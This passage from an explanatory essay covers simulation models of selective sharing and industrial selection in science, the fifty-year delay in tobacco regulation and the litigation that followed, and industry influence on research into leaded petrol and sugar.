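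Their remedy is to give each side equal space, with a fixed share reserved for each study, before anyone knows the results. If an advocate withholds a study, its share stays empty. When both sides draw their studies from the same population, the first advocate fills about a fifth of the reserved space and the second about four-fifths, and the average result the audience sees returns to 5. The remedy fails if advocates can move the unused space to their favourite results. It would suit an official panel that registers studies in advance better than a newspaper, which usually hears about studies only after they are finished.

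### Biased researchers and industrial selection

In these simulations, the scientists always reasoned from unbiased experiments. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, instead studied a community in which one scientist is biased and never changes. This scientist's experiments tend to favour the worse option, and because the others treat the results like anyone else's, the community never settles on the truth.

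One remedy they examined was to let scientists choose whom to trust. Weatherall and colleagues, who compare the two models, say this works better when studies are large, because a biased scientist is then easier to identify. If one laboratory keeps finding a 45% success rate in studies of a thousand patients while everyone else finds 55%, chance is not a plausible explanation. With ten patients per study, nobody would notice the difference. However, Weatherall and O'Connor found in other work that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can permanently split a community into opposed camps.

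A company can also bias a field in which no scientist is biased or corrupt. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors prescribed the drugs widely because they believed they would prevent deaths. In 1989 a randomised trial found that patients taking two of these drugs were much more likely to die.

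Cardiologists had disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and joined government advisory panels. When Winkle began to find dangerous side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he received industry money, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views. Larger studies of heartbeats would not have exposed the problem, because they still would not have counted deaths.

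To check that this process could work without corrupting anyone, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists. Funding could not affect the scientists' beliefs or choices. The true success rate was 50% for patients left untreated and 45% for those given the drug, but each scientist's method made these rates look somewhat higher or lower. From time to time a scientist left, and a newcomer learned the method of an existing scientist. Scientists who ran more trials were more likely to pass on their methods.

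The company funded extra trials for scientists whose methods made the drug look better than it was by more than a set margin. Suppose five of the 19 scientists who might train a newcomer get this funding, and it raises each one's output from 75 trials a round to 175. The chance that the newcomer learns from one of them rises from 26% to 45%, and the newcomer may then qualify for company funding too. In the simulations, this funding made the community less likely to settle on the better choice, and larger amounts reduced that likelihood further. It had no effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select.

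Public funding could make the bias worse. When a government agency in the model supported the most productive scientists, it gave extra money to people the company had made productive. The community did better if the agency ignored industry-funded work when it judged applicants. This would be hard in practice, since a scientist's reputation, staff and equipment may all depend partly on earlier industry grants.

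The simulations show that selection alone can bias a field. They cannot rule out that the money influenced individual heart researchers, and Holman and Bruner accept that there were conflicts of interest.

### How well do the models fit real cases?

In the main model, policy makers may hear about a study from the scientist who ran it and again from the propagandist, and they count it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because people tend to give more weight to what they hear repeatedly. When they ran the simulations without double counting, the pattern was similar, but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists.

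In the worked example, if the propagandist's repeats of the ten studies the policy maker heard directly no longer count, the odds rise about 1.5-fold instead of falling to 0.3 of their starting value. Without this double counting, a policy maker has to hear at least nine of the 20 studies directly to avoid being misled, rather than 16. A policy maker who hears only a few will be misled either way.

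The model also assumes a fixed number of possible answers and an endless supply of new studies. Schöppl (2025) argues in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* that this is too simple for most research outside drug trials. In Schöppl's alternative model, 30 scientists investigate a question with nine relevant pieces of evidence, which they exchange as arguments. Some pieces may be misleading, but all the scientists understand how each one bears on the question.

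A quarter of the scientists then worked in the industry's interest. In one version, they concentrated on the least informative questions, which slowed everyone down because colleagues spent time on these findings instead of better ones. In another version, they shared only true findings that happened to be misleading. This roughly doubled the community's average error during much of the debate, although in about a fifth of the runs there was no misleading evidence to share. The error later declined because the industry's scientists ran out of misleading findings to report, while the others kept discovering the remaining evidence.

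Schöppl's assumptions are deliberately optimistic, and real companies can usually commission another study. But the finding suggests that the permanent deception in the earlier model depends on a constant supply of misleading results. When those run out, selective sharing only delays people from reaching the correct belief, though a delay may be all that a company needs.

Weatherall and colleagues call their model a "how-potentially" model, meaning that it is realistic enough to describe processes that may really occur, not only what is possible. They think the model and the historical evidence together give strong reasons to believe the tobacco industry's strategy mattered. That argument has to depend mostly on the historical evidence. Nobody has measured how many studies legislators or smokers heard about in the 1950s, or from whom, so the model cannot show how far the strategy changed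 their beliefs.

The model also fits some parts of the tobacco story better than others. Selective sharing works in the model when the effect is small, but smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. With an effect that large, very few competent studies will give misleading results. The model fits the dispute over secondhand smoke much better, because the increase in risk was about 24% and some of the studies, such as Peter Lee's, were small.

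On smoking itself, the companies relied more on criticizing the methods and on research into other causes of cancer. For example, Weatherall and colleagues note that the industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos and lung cancer. Hueper was right about asbestos, but his findings could still make people less inclined to believe that cigarettes were to blame. Schöppl's model includes this effect, which is known as explaining away.

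Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that cigarettes cause lung cancer and, independently, a 50% chance that asbestos does, and is sure that at least one of them explains the rise in deaths. That leaves three equally likely possibilities (cigarettes alone, asbestos alone, or both), so the chance that cigarettes are a cause is about 67%. If the doctor then learns that asbestos causes lung cancer, the chance for cigarettes falls back to 50%. This reasoning is correct if the rise in deaths is all the doctor knows. It would be a mistake for someone who had read Doll and Hill, because asbestos does not explain why the lung cancer patients had smoked so much more than other patients.

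### Do people allow for what they have not been told?

The policy makers in the model make one serious reasoning error, which is to treat the propagandist's results as a random sample. A listener who knew that the propagandist had selected the results could learn a great deal from what was left out.

Suppose a policy maker hears only from the propagandist, but knows that there have been twenty studies and that the propagandist passes on every one that leans the wrong way. If five typical ones arrive, the policy maker can infer that the other fifteen were tied or favoured the new drug. Each such result is about 1.5 times as likely if the drug is better, so the twenty studies together raise the odds that it is better about 20-fold. A policy maker who took the five studies at face value would instead cut those odds to about a twentieth of their starting value.

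Economists have long argued that audiences should be sceptical of missing information in this way, and that a buyer should suspect the worst of a seller who will not show a test result. But the reasoning above requires knowing how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose among them, and people rarely know either. Cao and Sun also cite experiments in which people were less sceptical of missing information than they should have been, though these do not show that everyone ignores the problem completely.

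In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for selection when they know the selection rule. A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start.

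For example, someone who sees 130 and guesses "above" might then see 110, 130 and 150. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so they are 70 on average, and the best estimate is 110. A person who forgets the hidden numbers and averages the four visible ones will estimate 130.

Many participants did that. Among those who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. A control group had the same information but saw a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each hidden number. They made much smaller errors in the direction of their first guess.

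Enke then tested whether people had failed to think of the hidden numbers or had found the correction too difficult. An on-screen reminder to consider what they could not see reduced the error by about half. Making the arithmetic harder increased the error, even when working out a hidden number was as easy as before. Both results suggest that the hidden numbers often did not come to mind. A newspaper reader has a harder task than Enke's participants, since nobody explains how a company or an editor chose which studies to mention.

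In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write positive and negative articles containing selected facts, exaggerations or inventions, and randomly assigned people to read them. The lies had a large effect on readers' opinions, but no larger than true statements selected from mainstream news reports. In *Truth Wins*, which reports four experiments with people and language models, messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false, and people were more likely to share them. Neither paper tested scientific evidence from an industry, but both suggest that a company would gain little persuasive power by inventing results when it could select real ones.

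## How much did the doubt delay tobacco regulation?

Specialists largely agreed by 1959 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not give a federal agency the power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. The companies' denials probably account for part of the fifty-year delay, but it is hard to say how much, because governments that fully accepted the science also moved slowly.

### Regulation in the United States and Britain

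When the Surgeon General's advisers reported in 1964, as many as 60–70% of young and middle-aged American men and almost half of young women smoked (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, 2014). The advisers called for "appropriate remedial action" but left Congress to decide what that should be.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted first, ruling in June 1964 that cigarette packs and advertisements must warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. Congress overrode the commission in 1965 with a law that required only a statement on the pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and temporarily barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. The label also helped tobacco companies in court, because they could now argue that they had warned their customers.

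The table sets the main national measures beside the share of adults who smoked.

| Date | United States | US adults who smoked | Britain | British adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Congress requires a mild warning on packs | 42% | Government bans cigarette advertising on television | No comparable figure |
| 1970–71 | Congress bans advertising on television and radio and strengthens the warning | 37% (1970) | Warnings appear on packs | 45% (1974) |
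| 1984 | Congress requires four rotating warnings | 30% (1985) | – | 34% |
| 2000 | Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no power over cigarettes | 23% | – | 27% |
| 2003 | – | 22% | Ban on most remaining advertising takes effect | 26% |
| 2007 | – | 20% | England bans smoking in indoor workplaces and public places | 21% |
| 2009 | Congress gives the FDA power over cigarettes | 21% | – | 21% |

The table leaves out taxes and local laws, which made up much of tobacco regulation in the United States. Many American cities and states banned smoking in workplaces long before England did.

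By 2009 the industry was no longer united. Philip Morris supported the law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, while its main rivals opposed it.

### What smokers believed

In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, about 90% of Americans told pollsters that they had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed that it was one of the causes. Public opinion was close to medical opinion at the time, since neither of the big cohort studies had published results.

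Many smokers were still unconvinced that smoking caused lung cancer after specialists had accepted it. In a 1966 federal survey, 45% of smokers said that they didn't know whether cigarettes caused lung cancer, or that cigarettes probably or definitely did not. About six in ten men and women agreed that the link was "not yet proved because it is only based on statistics", a claim the industry's research committee had been making to newspapers for a decade.

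Most smokers in the survey also agreed that people would not be convinced until the tobacco industry itself said smoking was harmful. This is some of the most direct evidence that the industry's denials mattered, though people often agree with statements an interviewer reads to them.

In 1980 about half of smokers still did not know that smoking causes most cases of lung cancer. By 1985 about 85% accepted that it was a cause, and in 1990 Gallup found that 94% of all Americans did. The public therefore took about thirty years longer than specialists to reach near-agreement.

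People can accept that smoking causes cancer and still underestimate the danger. In a 1959 poll for the tobacco industry, only 11% of respondents picked smoking a pack a day as one of the habits most dangerous to life, fewer than the 15% who picked having two alcoholic drinks a day. As late as 1995, 30% to 40% of smokers did not acknowledge that their own risk of heart disease and cancer was above average.

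Doctors and health officials, as well as the companies, reassured smokers. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68% of smokers either thought that moderate smoking was safe or did not know. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* traces the belief that moderate smoking was safe partly to doctors and health officials, who in the 1950s usually warned against "excessive" smoking. In 1957 a television interviewer asked Surgeon General Burney whether people should stop smoking, and he said no. He considered smoking excessive at two packs a day or more for twenty or thirty years, although Doll and Hill had already found a higher risk among much lighter smokers.

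### Other obstacles

Nicotine addiction was itself an obstacle to regulation. Many smokers who wanted to quit could not, and politicians hesitated to tax or restrict a product that close to half of all adults used every day.

Smith (2008), in *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, collected 57 surveys and found that about 40% of American doctors smoked in the 1960s. A 1964 editorial suggested that doctors try to quit once and, if they failed, "forget about it". In Australia, only 39% of doctors advised patients not to smoke in 1964, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among Australian physicians*, but 91% did by 1982.

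Governments also needed the revenue from tobacco taxes. Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister, wrote in his diary in 1956 that if people really believed smoking would give them lung cancer, it would be "the end of the Budget", as the historian Virginia Berridge told the BBC (2023). When the Royal College of Physicians recommended higher tobacco taxes in 1962, British officials objected that these would penalise the poor and hurt tobacco growers in Rhodesia.

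Tobacco was a major crop in several southern US states, whose representatives held senior positions on congressional committees. The government supported the price of tobacco leaf until 2004, so for forty years one department helped farmers grow tobacco while another warned people not to smoke it. Cigarette companies also gave money to election campaigns. Politicians who received more tended to vote the industry's way, but companies give most readily to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell how many votes the money changed.

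Some ministers doubted that smoking was the state's business. In 1960 Australia's health minister released expert findings linking cigarettes to cancer and said the findings came from the highest medical authorities. "*Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers*" quotes the minister as concluding that beyond this "the matter was one for private decision". In Britain, Lord Hailsham told the tobacco companies in 1962 that the government accepted the scientific case but did not want "any catastrophic change in smoking habits". Berridge notes that Hailsham was a non-smoker who saw himself as surrounded by a cabinet, a Parliament and an electorate of smokers.

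### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The question of what share of the delay each obstacle caused may have no answer. Suppose public doubt would block a law until 1975 and farm-state politicians would block it until 1985, but without either it would have passed in 1960. Removing only the doubt would not make the law pass any sooner, because the politicians would still block it until 1985. Removing only the politicians would make it pass ten years sooner, and removing both would make it pass twenty-five years sooner. The doubt therefore caused none of the delay if the politicians are still there, or fifteen years of it if they are not.

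The obstacles also strengthened one another. Kenneth Robinson, Britain's health minister in the later 1960s, said public opinion had held him back more than money. If the industry's denials keep smokers unconvinced, they make voters more hostile to regulation, give politicians from tobacco states a respectable reason to oppose it, and give addicted smokers a reason to put off quitting.

Britain is the most useful comparison because its government had accepted the evidence by 1957. Berridge's *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection* describes a British industry that was closer to the government than the American one and did not rely on public relations. If publicity had been the main cause of delay, Britain should have acted much sooner than the United States. It banned television advertising about five years before Congress did, but warnings appeared on British packs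 six years later than on American ones.

British smokers were slow to respond too. In a 1960 government survey, everyone except one 87-year-old non-smoker had heard of the link between smoking and lung cancer. Fewer accepted it as proved, and hardly anyone had quit because of it.

However, the British case does not show what would have happened without industry influence. British manufacturers had paid Fisher as a consultant, and their chairman defended them on television when the Royal College's report came out. A company that can negotiate quietly with ministers may also have less need for a publicity campaign.

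Doctors offer another comparison, since they could judge the evidence better than most people. By the 1980s, fewer than 10% of American doctors smoked, compared with about 30% of all adults. Better information may explain some of the difference, but doctors were also richer and better educated, and people with more money and education quit more often in general. Even among doctors, the decline in smoking took about twenty years.

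Changes over time give somewhat stronger evidence that publicity mattered. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission applied the Fairness Doctrine to cigarettes, so stations that ran cigarette commercials also had to broadcast messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% over the next three years. When the commercials ended in 1971, stations no longer had to run the opposing messages, and by 1973 consumption had risen by about 4%. Other things also changed in those years, but the pattern suggests that smokers responded to the messages.

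On this evidence, Congress would probably not have acted much earlier than the mid-1960s even if the companies had kept quiet. Their denials more likely weakened the early laws and slowed the decline in smoking afterwards, while many smokers still thought the question was open.

Delays have also continued long after the companies stopped denying that smoking kills. The 2009 law required the FDA to put pictures of smoking's effects on cigarette packs. A court blocked the first set in 2012, holding that it violated the companies' freedom of speech. The FDA finished a second set in March 2020, but *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that lawsuits from manufacturers again kept the pictures off the packs.

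### What estimates of lives lost assume

The best-known estimate is that at least 8 million Americans avoided an early death between 1964 and 2012 because smoking declined. *New JAMA Study* (Myers, 2014) summarises the research behind it, which compared what happened with a model in which people kept starting and quitting as they had before 1964. *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014) adds that smoking still killed about 20 million Americans over roughly the same period.

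Neither number measures the effect of the doubt. The 8 million people benefited from the whole change in smoking after 1964, whatever caused it. Many of the 20 million would have died even if the companies had told the truth in 1954, because some had already smoked for decades and others would have kept smoking anyway.

Estimating the harm caused by the doubt requires an assumption about how much earlier smoking would have declined without it. American smoking fell from 42% of adults in 1965 to 19% in 2010, or about half a percentage point a year. If the same decline had started five years earlier, the share of adults who smoked at any given time would have been about 2.5 percentage points lower, which is roughly 4 million people. In the early 2000s, the United States had 45 to 50 million smokers, and smoking killed about 440,000 Americans a year, or about one for every hundred smokers. At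 that rate, 4 million fewer smokers would eventually mean about 40,000 fewer deaths a year, or a million over 25 years.

This calculation is only a rough guide to scale. It doesn't show that the denials caused a delay of five years rather than one or fifteen, and people who quit smoking keep some of the extra risk. But it does show that even a short delay would have been very harmful.

Models of particular policies also show that most deaths from a delay in regulation occur decades later, so an early count would miss them. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model of smokeless tobacco* estimates what would have happened if the United States had adopted no new tobacco policies after 1993. Smoking would have been about a third more common in 2017. The policies had prevented about 436,000 deaths by then, but the model projects 7.5 million by 2067, because most of the deaths prevented when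 people quit or never start smoking would have occurred decades later.

A delay in regulation may not change smoking rates in the long run. *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* compares picture warnings that start in 2012 with the same warnings starting in 2022. The earlier start lowers the smoking rate in 2022 from 13.6% to 12.3%, but by 2100 the rate is 4.2% in both cases. The delay harms only people who smoke in the years between.

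All these models rely on the assumption that each policy would have the same effect in another place or decade as it had in earlier studies. Brazil's experience is some evidence that strong policies can work quickly. The smoking rate there fell from 35% in 1989 to 17% in 2010, while *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* estimates that it would have fallen only to 31% without new policies. Higher prices accounted for about half of the reduction.

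### The state lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

For forty years smokers sued the tobacco companies and almost always lost, partly because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue, seeking the money it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not blame these losses on a choice the state had made.

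The companies settled separately with Mississippi and three other states, then reached an agreement with the remaining 46 in November 1998. They promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and to close the CTR and the Tobacco Institute, the two bodies that had done most to spread doubt.

The settlement also led the biggest companies to raise their prices by 45 cents a pack on the day the states signed it. The increase probably did more to reduce smoking than the closure of the CTR. By then about nine in ten Americans already believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

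### The racketeering remedies

The federal government originally sought $280 billion in its racketeering case, which it said the tobacco companies had earned through fraud. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the law allowed only remedies that would prevent future violations, so Judge Kessler could not make the companies pay for past ones.

Her 2006 order instead banned false statements about cigarettes and descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", which had led many smokers who might have quit to switch brands. According to Tobacco Control Laws, the companies also had to give the government detailed marketing data for ten years. They had to publish "corrective statements" on five subjects, including the addictiveness of nicotine, the harm from secondhand smoke, and the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine.

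The companies contested the wording of the statements for years, and in 2015 the appeals court removed a line saying they had deliberately deceived the public. The statements ran on television and in newspapers in 2017 and 2018, more than eleven years after the judgment. They then appeared on packs for two years and on company websites, where they must stay permanently, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *History of the Racketeering Lawsuit Against the Tobacco Industry* (2024).

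Signs in shops took longer still, because the companies fought them in court for 16 years. About 200,000 stores had to display them from October 2023. Tobacco Reporter's *Firms Start Posting Warning Statements* quotes one sign: "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." The requirement ended on June 30, 2025, according to CSP Daily News' *Tobacco signage requirements expire*, so only the corrective statements on the websites remain compulsory.

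### "Everyone knew"

Individual smokers and their families still sue tobacco companies, which have used two defences that are hard to reconcile. One is that scientists had not settled whether smoking was dangerous, so the companies were entitled to deny it. The other is that the public had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so nobody could have been deceived. KFF Health News' *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court* describes the second as a favourite in current cases.

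The defences do not contradict each other, since people can believe something before scientists prove it. One historian testifying for the companies gave the example of chicken soup, which people took for colds long before anyone studied it. But the companies had told the public for decades that the danger was unproven, and it is hard to argue both that this was honest advice and that no one took it seriously.

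In 1984 the industry's law firms set up a committee to prepare such arguments. It recruited historians and had researchers search newspapers, songs and films for warnings about smoking. At least 18 historians later testified for the companies in 27 cases. The lawyers decided against using their best-prepared witness, who had written a book on cigarettes, because some of his findings conflicted with their defence.

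The historians were right that the press had covered the cancer research heavily. But they often cited the share of people in the 1954 poll who had heard of the link between smoking and cancer, and gave less attention to the much smaller share who believed it. The polling company called one historian's use of its figures misleading.

Most of them also left out the companies' internal papers, saying they were studying only what the public could have known. In *Appendix for Fumo*, a historian hired by one of the law firms recalls being told to look only at "common knowledge" of the health risks and the difficulty of quitting. Even a careful historian working within these limits would find many warnings and little about the industry's efforts to counter them.

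In *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, Proctor (2006) similarly criticizes medical historians who testified that honest scientific doubts lasted well beyond the 1950s. Proctor has also been a paid witness, for smokers. Tobacco companies later demanded the manuscript of his unfinished book and three years of his emails, according to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*.

The "everyone knew" defence has also succeeded outside the United States. South Korea's Supreme Court rejected a claim that cigarette makers had given inadequate warnings, because it held that smokers already knew the risks. *Epidemiological evidence in law* objects that many long-term smokers start as children and may not fully understand the danger until they are addicted.

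## Did the lead, sugar and oil industries do the same?

Oil companies came closest to the tobacco strategy, because they publicly disputed findings that independent scientists had already established. Makers of leaded petrol had less need to dispute findings, since for about forty years they paid for most of the research behind the accepted view. The sugar industry promoted research into preventing tooth decay without eating less sugar, but did not deny that sugar rots teeth.

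### Leaded petrol

Early car engines tended to "knock" when fuel ignited at the wrong moment. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell it. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil plant died of lead poisoning.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in April 1925 that exhaust fumes would poison people too gradually for anyone to notice. In a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that leaded petrol would be in "nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised the danger. The Surgeon General held a hearing the next month and appointed a committee, which examined 252 men over about seven months. It found no good grounds for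 a ban but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure. It asked the government to continue the research, but the government left that work to the industry.

Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati, did much of it. He was Ethyl's medical director and also ran a university laboratory that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had paid to set up. His case for leaded petrol had four steps:

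1. Everyone absorbs some lead, because it occurs naturally in soil and food. Kehoe found it even in farmers in a remote part of Mexico, who lived far from any traffic.
2. The body gets rid of lead about as fast as it takes it in. Kehoe tested this on volunteers who ate or breathed measured amounts.
3. Lead does no harm below a threshold. He saw no poisoning in workers with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL).
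4. Ordinary people had much less than that, so exhaust fumes were safe.

In the first step, Kehoe mistook common lead exposure for natural exposure. The Mexican farmers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor guide to life without industrial lead. The third step depended on Kehoe's definition of harm. He looked for obvious illness in adult workers, so he could not have noticed a small effect on children's brains.

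Kehoe also put the burden of proof on his critics. He told the 1925 hearing that the companies would stop selling the additive if anyone showed it was dangerous, but few people outside his laboratory could have done so. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the ability to measure small enough quantities of lead became widespread only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. When Ethyl asked to put more lead in each gallon in the late 1950s, the Public Health Service agreed, though its advisers regretted that the government had never done the studies the first committee had requested.

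Kehoe may well have been sincere, and his research helped make lead factories safer. In *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) writes that the most interesting figures in that history are intelligent and often well-meaning scientists who thought they knew best how to manage pollution. But the companies had given most of the field's money and equipment to one man with a reassuring theory, which is a large-scale example of industrial selection.

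The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own equipment kept contaminating his samples, so he built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories. In 1965 he used the amount of lead in rocks, and how it passes through soil and food, to estimate that people not exposed to industrial lead would have about 0.25 µg/dL in their blood, compared with about 25 µg/dL in the typical American.

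Both men agreed that 25 was typical. Kehoe considered it close to natural and safely below 80. Patterson estimated that ordinary people carried a hundred times the natural amount, and that their level was only about a third of that at which workers fell ill. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it because he expected readers to see its faults.

Patterson and two colleagues then measured lead in old layers of Greenland ice. They reported in 1969 that it had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, most sharply after 1940. Later researchers put the natural level of lead in blood even lower than Patterson had. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates it at 0.016 µg/dL. In the late 1970s, nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 µg/dL, over 600 times that estimate.

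*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* gives 1970 figures of about 89 billion gallons of petrol and roughly 2.2 grams of lead per gallon, which works out to nearly a kilogram of lead for every American that year.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent assessment of airborne lead. The council left Patterson off its panel. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that several panel members, consultants and contributors had links to the oil and lead additive industries. The EPA did not rely on the panel's 1972 report, but the lead industry cited it to reassure the public. An assessment report is usually the best evidence of a consensus, but it can be misleading when the industry has funded many of the available experts.

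### Needleman's study of children's teeth

None of this showed that ordinary amounts of lead did harm. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist then at Harvard, looked for effects in children who seemed healthy. The lead level in blood mostly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston.

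Their 1979 paper compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. None of the 39 other variables the researchers examined explained the differences in test scores. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, had also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, and reported more problems at each higher level of lead.

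A gap of 4.5 IQ points is hard to notice in one child, but it matters across a population. If the average falls from 100 to 95.5 and the spread stays the same, the share of children below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, roughly doubles from 2.3% to 4.5%.

Some of the criticism of Needleman was reasonable. In 1983 an expert panel convened by the EPA concluded that his analysis neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harm children. He reanalysed the data, and the agency later accepted the result.

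In 1991 the psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. They said he had chosen which children and variables to include in ways that favoured his conclusion. Both had examined his data as experts for lead companies in a pollution lawsuit. The University of Pittsburgh, where he had moved, held a public hearing and cleared him of misconduct in 1992. The federal Office of Research Integrity also found no misconduct, but it found errors in the 1979 paper, and the journal printed a correction in 1994.

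By then the argument no longer depended on his study. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven cohort studies. IQ fell by about 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, but by only 1.9 points more between 10 and 20. The damage per microgram was greatest at low levels, the opposite of what would be expected if there were a safe threshold. American health officials now act when a child's blood lead reaches 3.5 µg/dL, less than a twentieth of Kehoe's threshold.

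Leaded petrol disappeared partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases. From 1974 the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel for cars that had them. General Motors, which had helped create Ethyl, now needed fuel without lead. As the use of lead in petrol fell, Americans' average blood lead dropped by 37% between 1976 and 1980. If most of the lead in people's blood had been natural, the average would have barely changed.

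### Sugar and tooth decay

American sugar companies founded the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943. In its 1950 annual report, the foundation said it wanted to control tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Most dentists at the time thought that eating less sugar, a carbohydrate, was the only practical way to prevent decay. In 1954, the TIRC hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate director.

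In the late 1960s the National Institute of Dental Research, a government agency, was planning a programme to eliminate tooth decay within ten years. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the foundation held its own expert meeting on tooth decay in October 1969, and eight of the nine members of the government's steering committee took part. The one who did not was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had helped to identify ordinary sugar as the worst cause of decay.

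The foundation then sent the institute a report on research priorities. The institute used 78% of that report in its 1971 call for contract applications. The borrowed text made up 110 of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, and about a third of it was copied word for word. The institute left out a standard test for ranking foods by how much decay they cause, although members of its own task force had agreed in 1970 that they needed one.

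The sugar industry favoured an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay. Neither came into wide use, and fluoride treatments and sealants worked better. By 1980 decay in children had fallen by more than 30%, but 64% of children still had some. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause decay. The proposal failed mainly because of lobbying, but also because there was no accepted test for identifying such foods.

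It is less clear whether the foundation changed anyone's mind. In September 1969, before the foundation submitted its report, the institute's scientific director told a foundation symposium that eliminating sugar was no more practical than flying a jet at the speed of light. Officials may already have agreed with the industry. The history also relies on the papers of one scientific adviser, which cover only part of what the foundation did.

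### Sugar and heart disease

The better-known accusation concerns heart disease. In 1965 the foundation commissioned nutrition researchers at Harvard to review the evidence on diet, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967. The foundation paid $6,500, or nearly $50,000 in 2016 money, according to Law Street Media. According to UCSF (2016), the review found "no doubt" that the only change in diet needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. The review did not mention the foundation's funding.

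*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), which revealed the payment, argued that the review had played down the evidence against sugar. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagreed in *Science* in 2018. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) sets out their case. The Harvard group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry disliked the result, so these scientists were evidently willing to disappoint a sponsor. The sugar industry approached them after that study. Food companies often funded nutrition research in the 1960s, and journals did not require authors to disclose the funding.

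In *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Stanton Glantz replied that the researchers' earlier work was irrelevant. They argued that the review had judged studies of sugar more harshly than studies of fat, and that scientists in the 1960s already knew to apply one standard to both. They also denied having concluded that the review changed dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that the four had said as much in interviews. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* does quote Glantz as saying that the review delayed a consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades".

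Johns and Oppenheimer make the stronger case about the review's effect. The American Heart Association had already advised people to limit saturated fat, and the rival theory was weak. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* notes that the theory's supporters relied mainly on comparisons between countries, which are easily confounded. But even if the Harvard scientists were sincere, funding them could have been industrial selection, and the review could still have been useful propaganda.

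*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* complicates the historians' account because it reports that Fredrick Stare, one of the review's authors, had received sugar industry funding since 1944. But the early grant it identifies was for research on tooth decay, so that grant does not show that the industry bought his views on fat.

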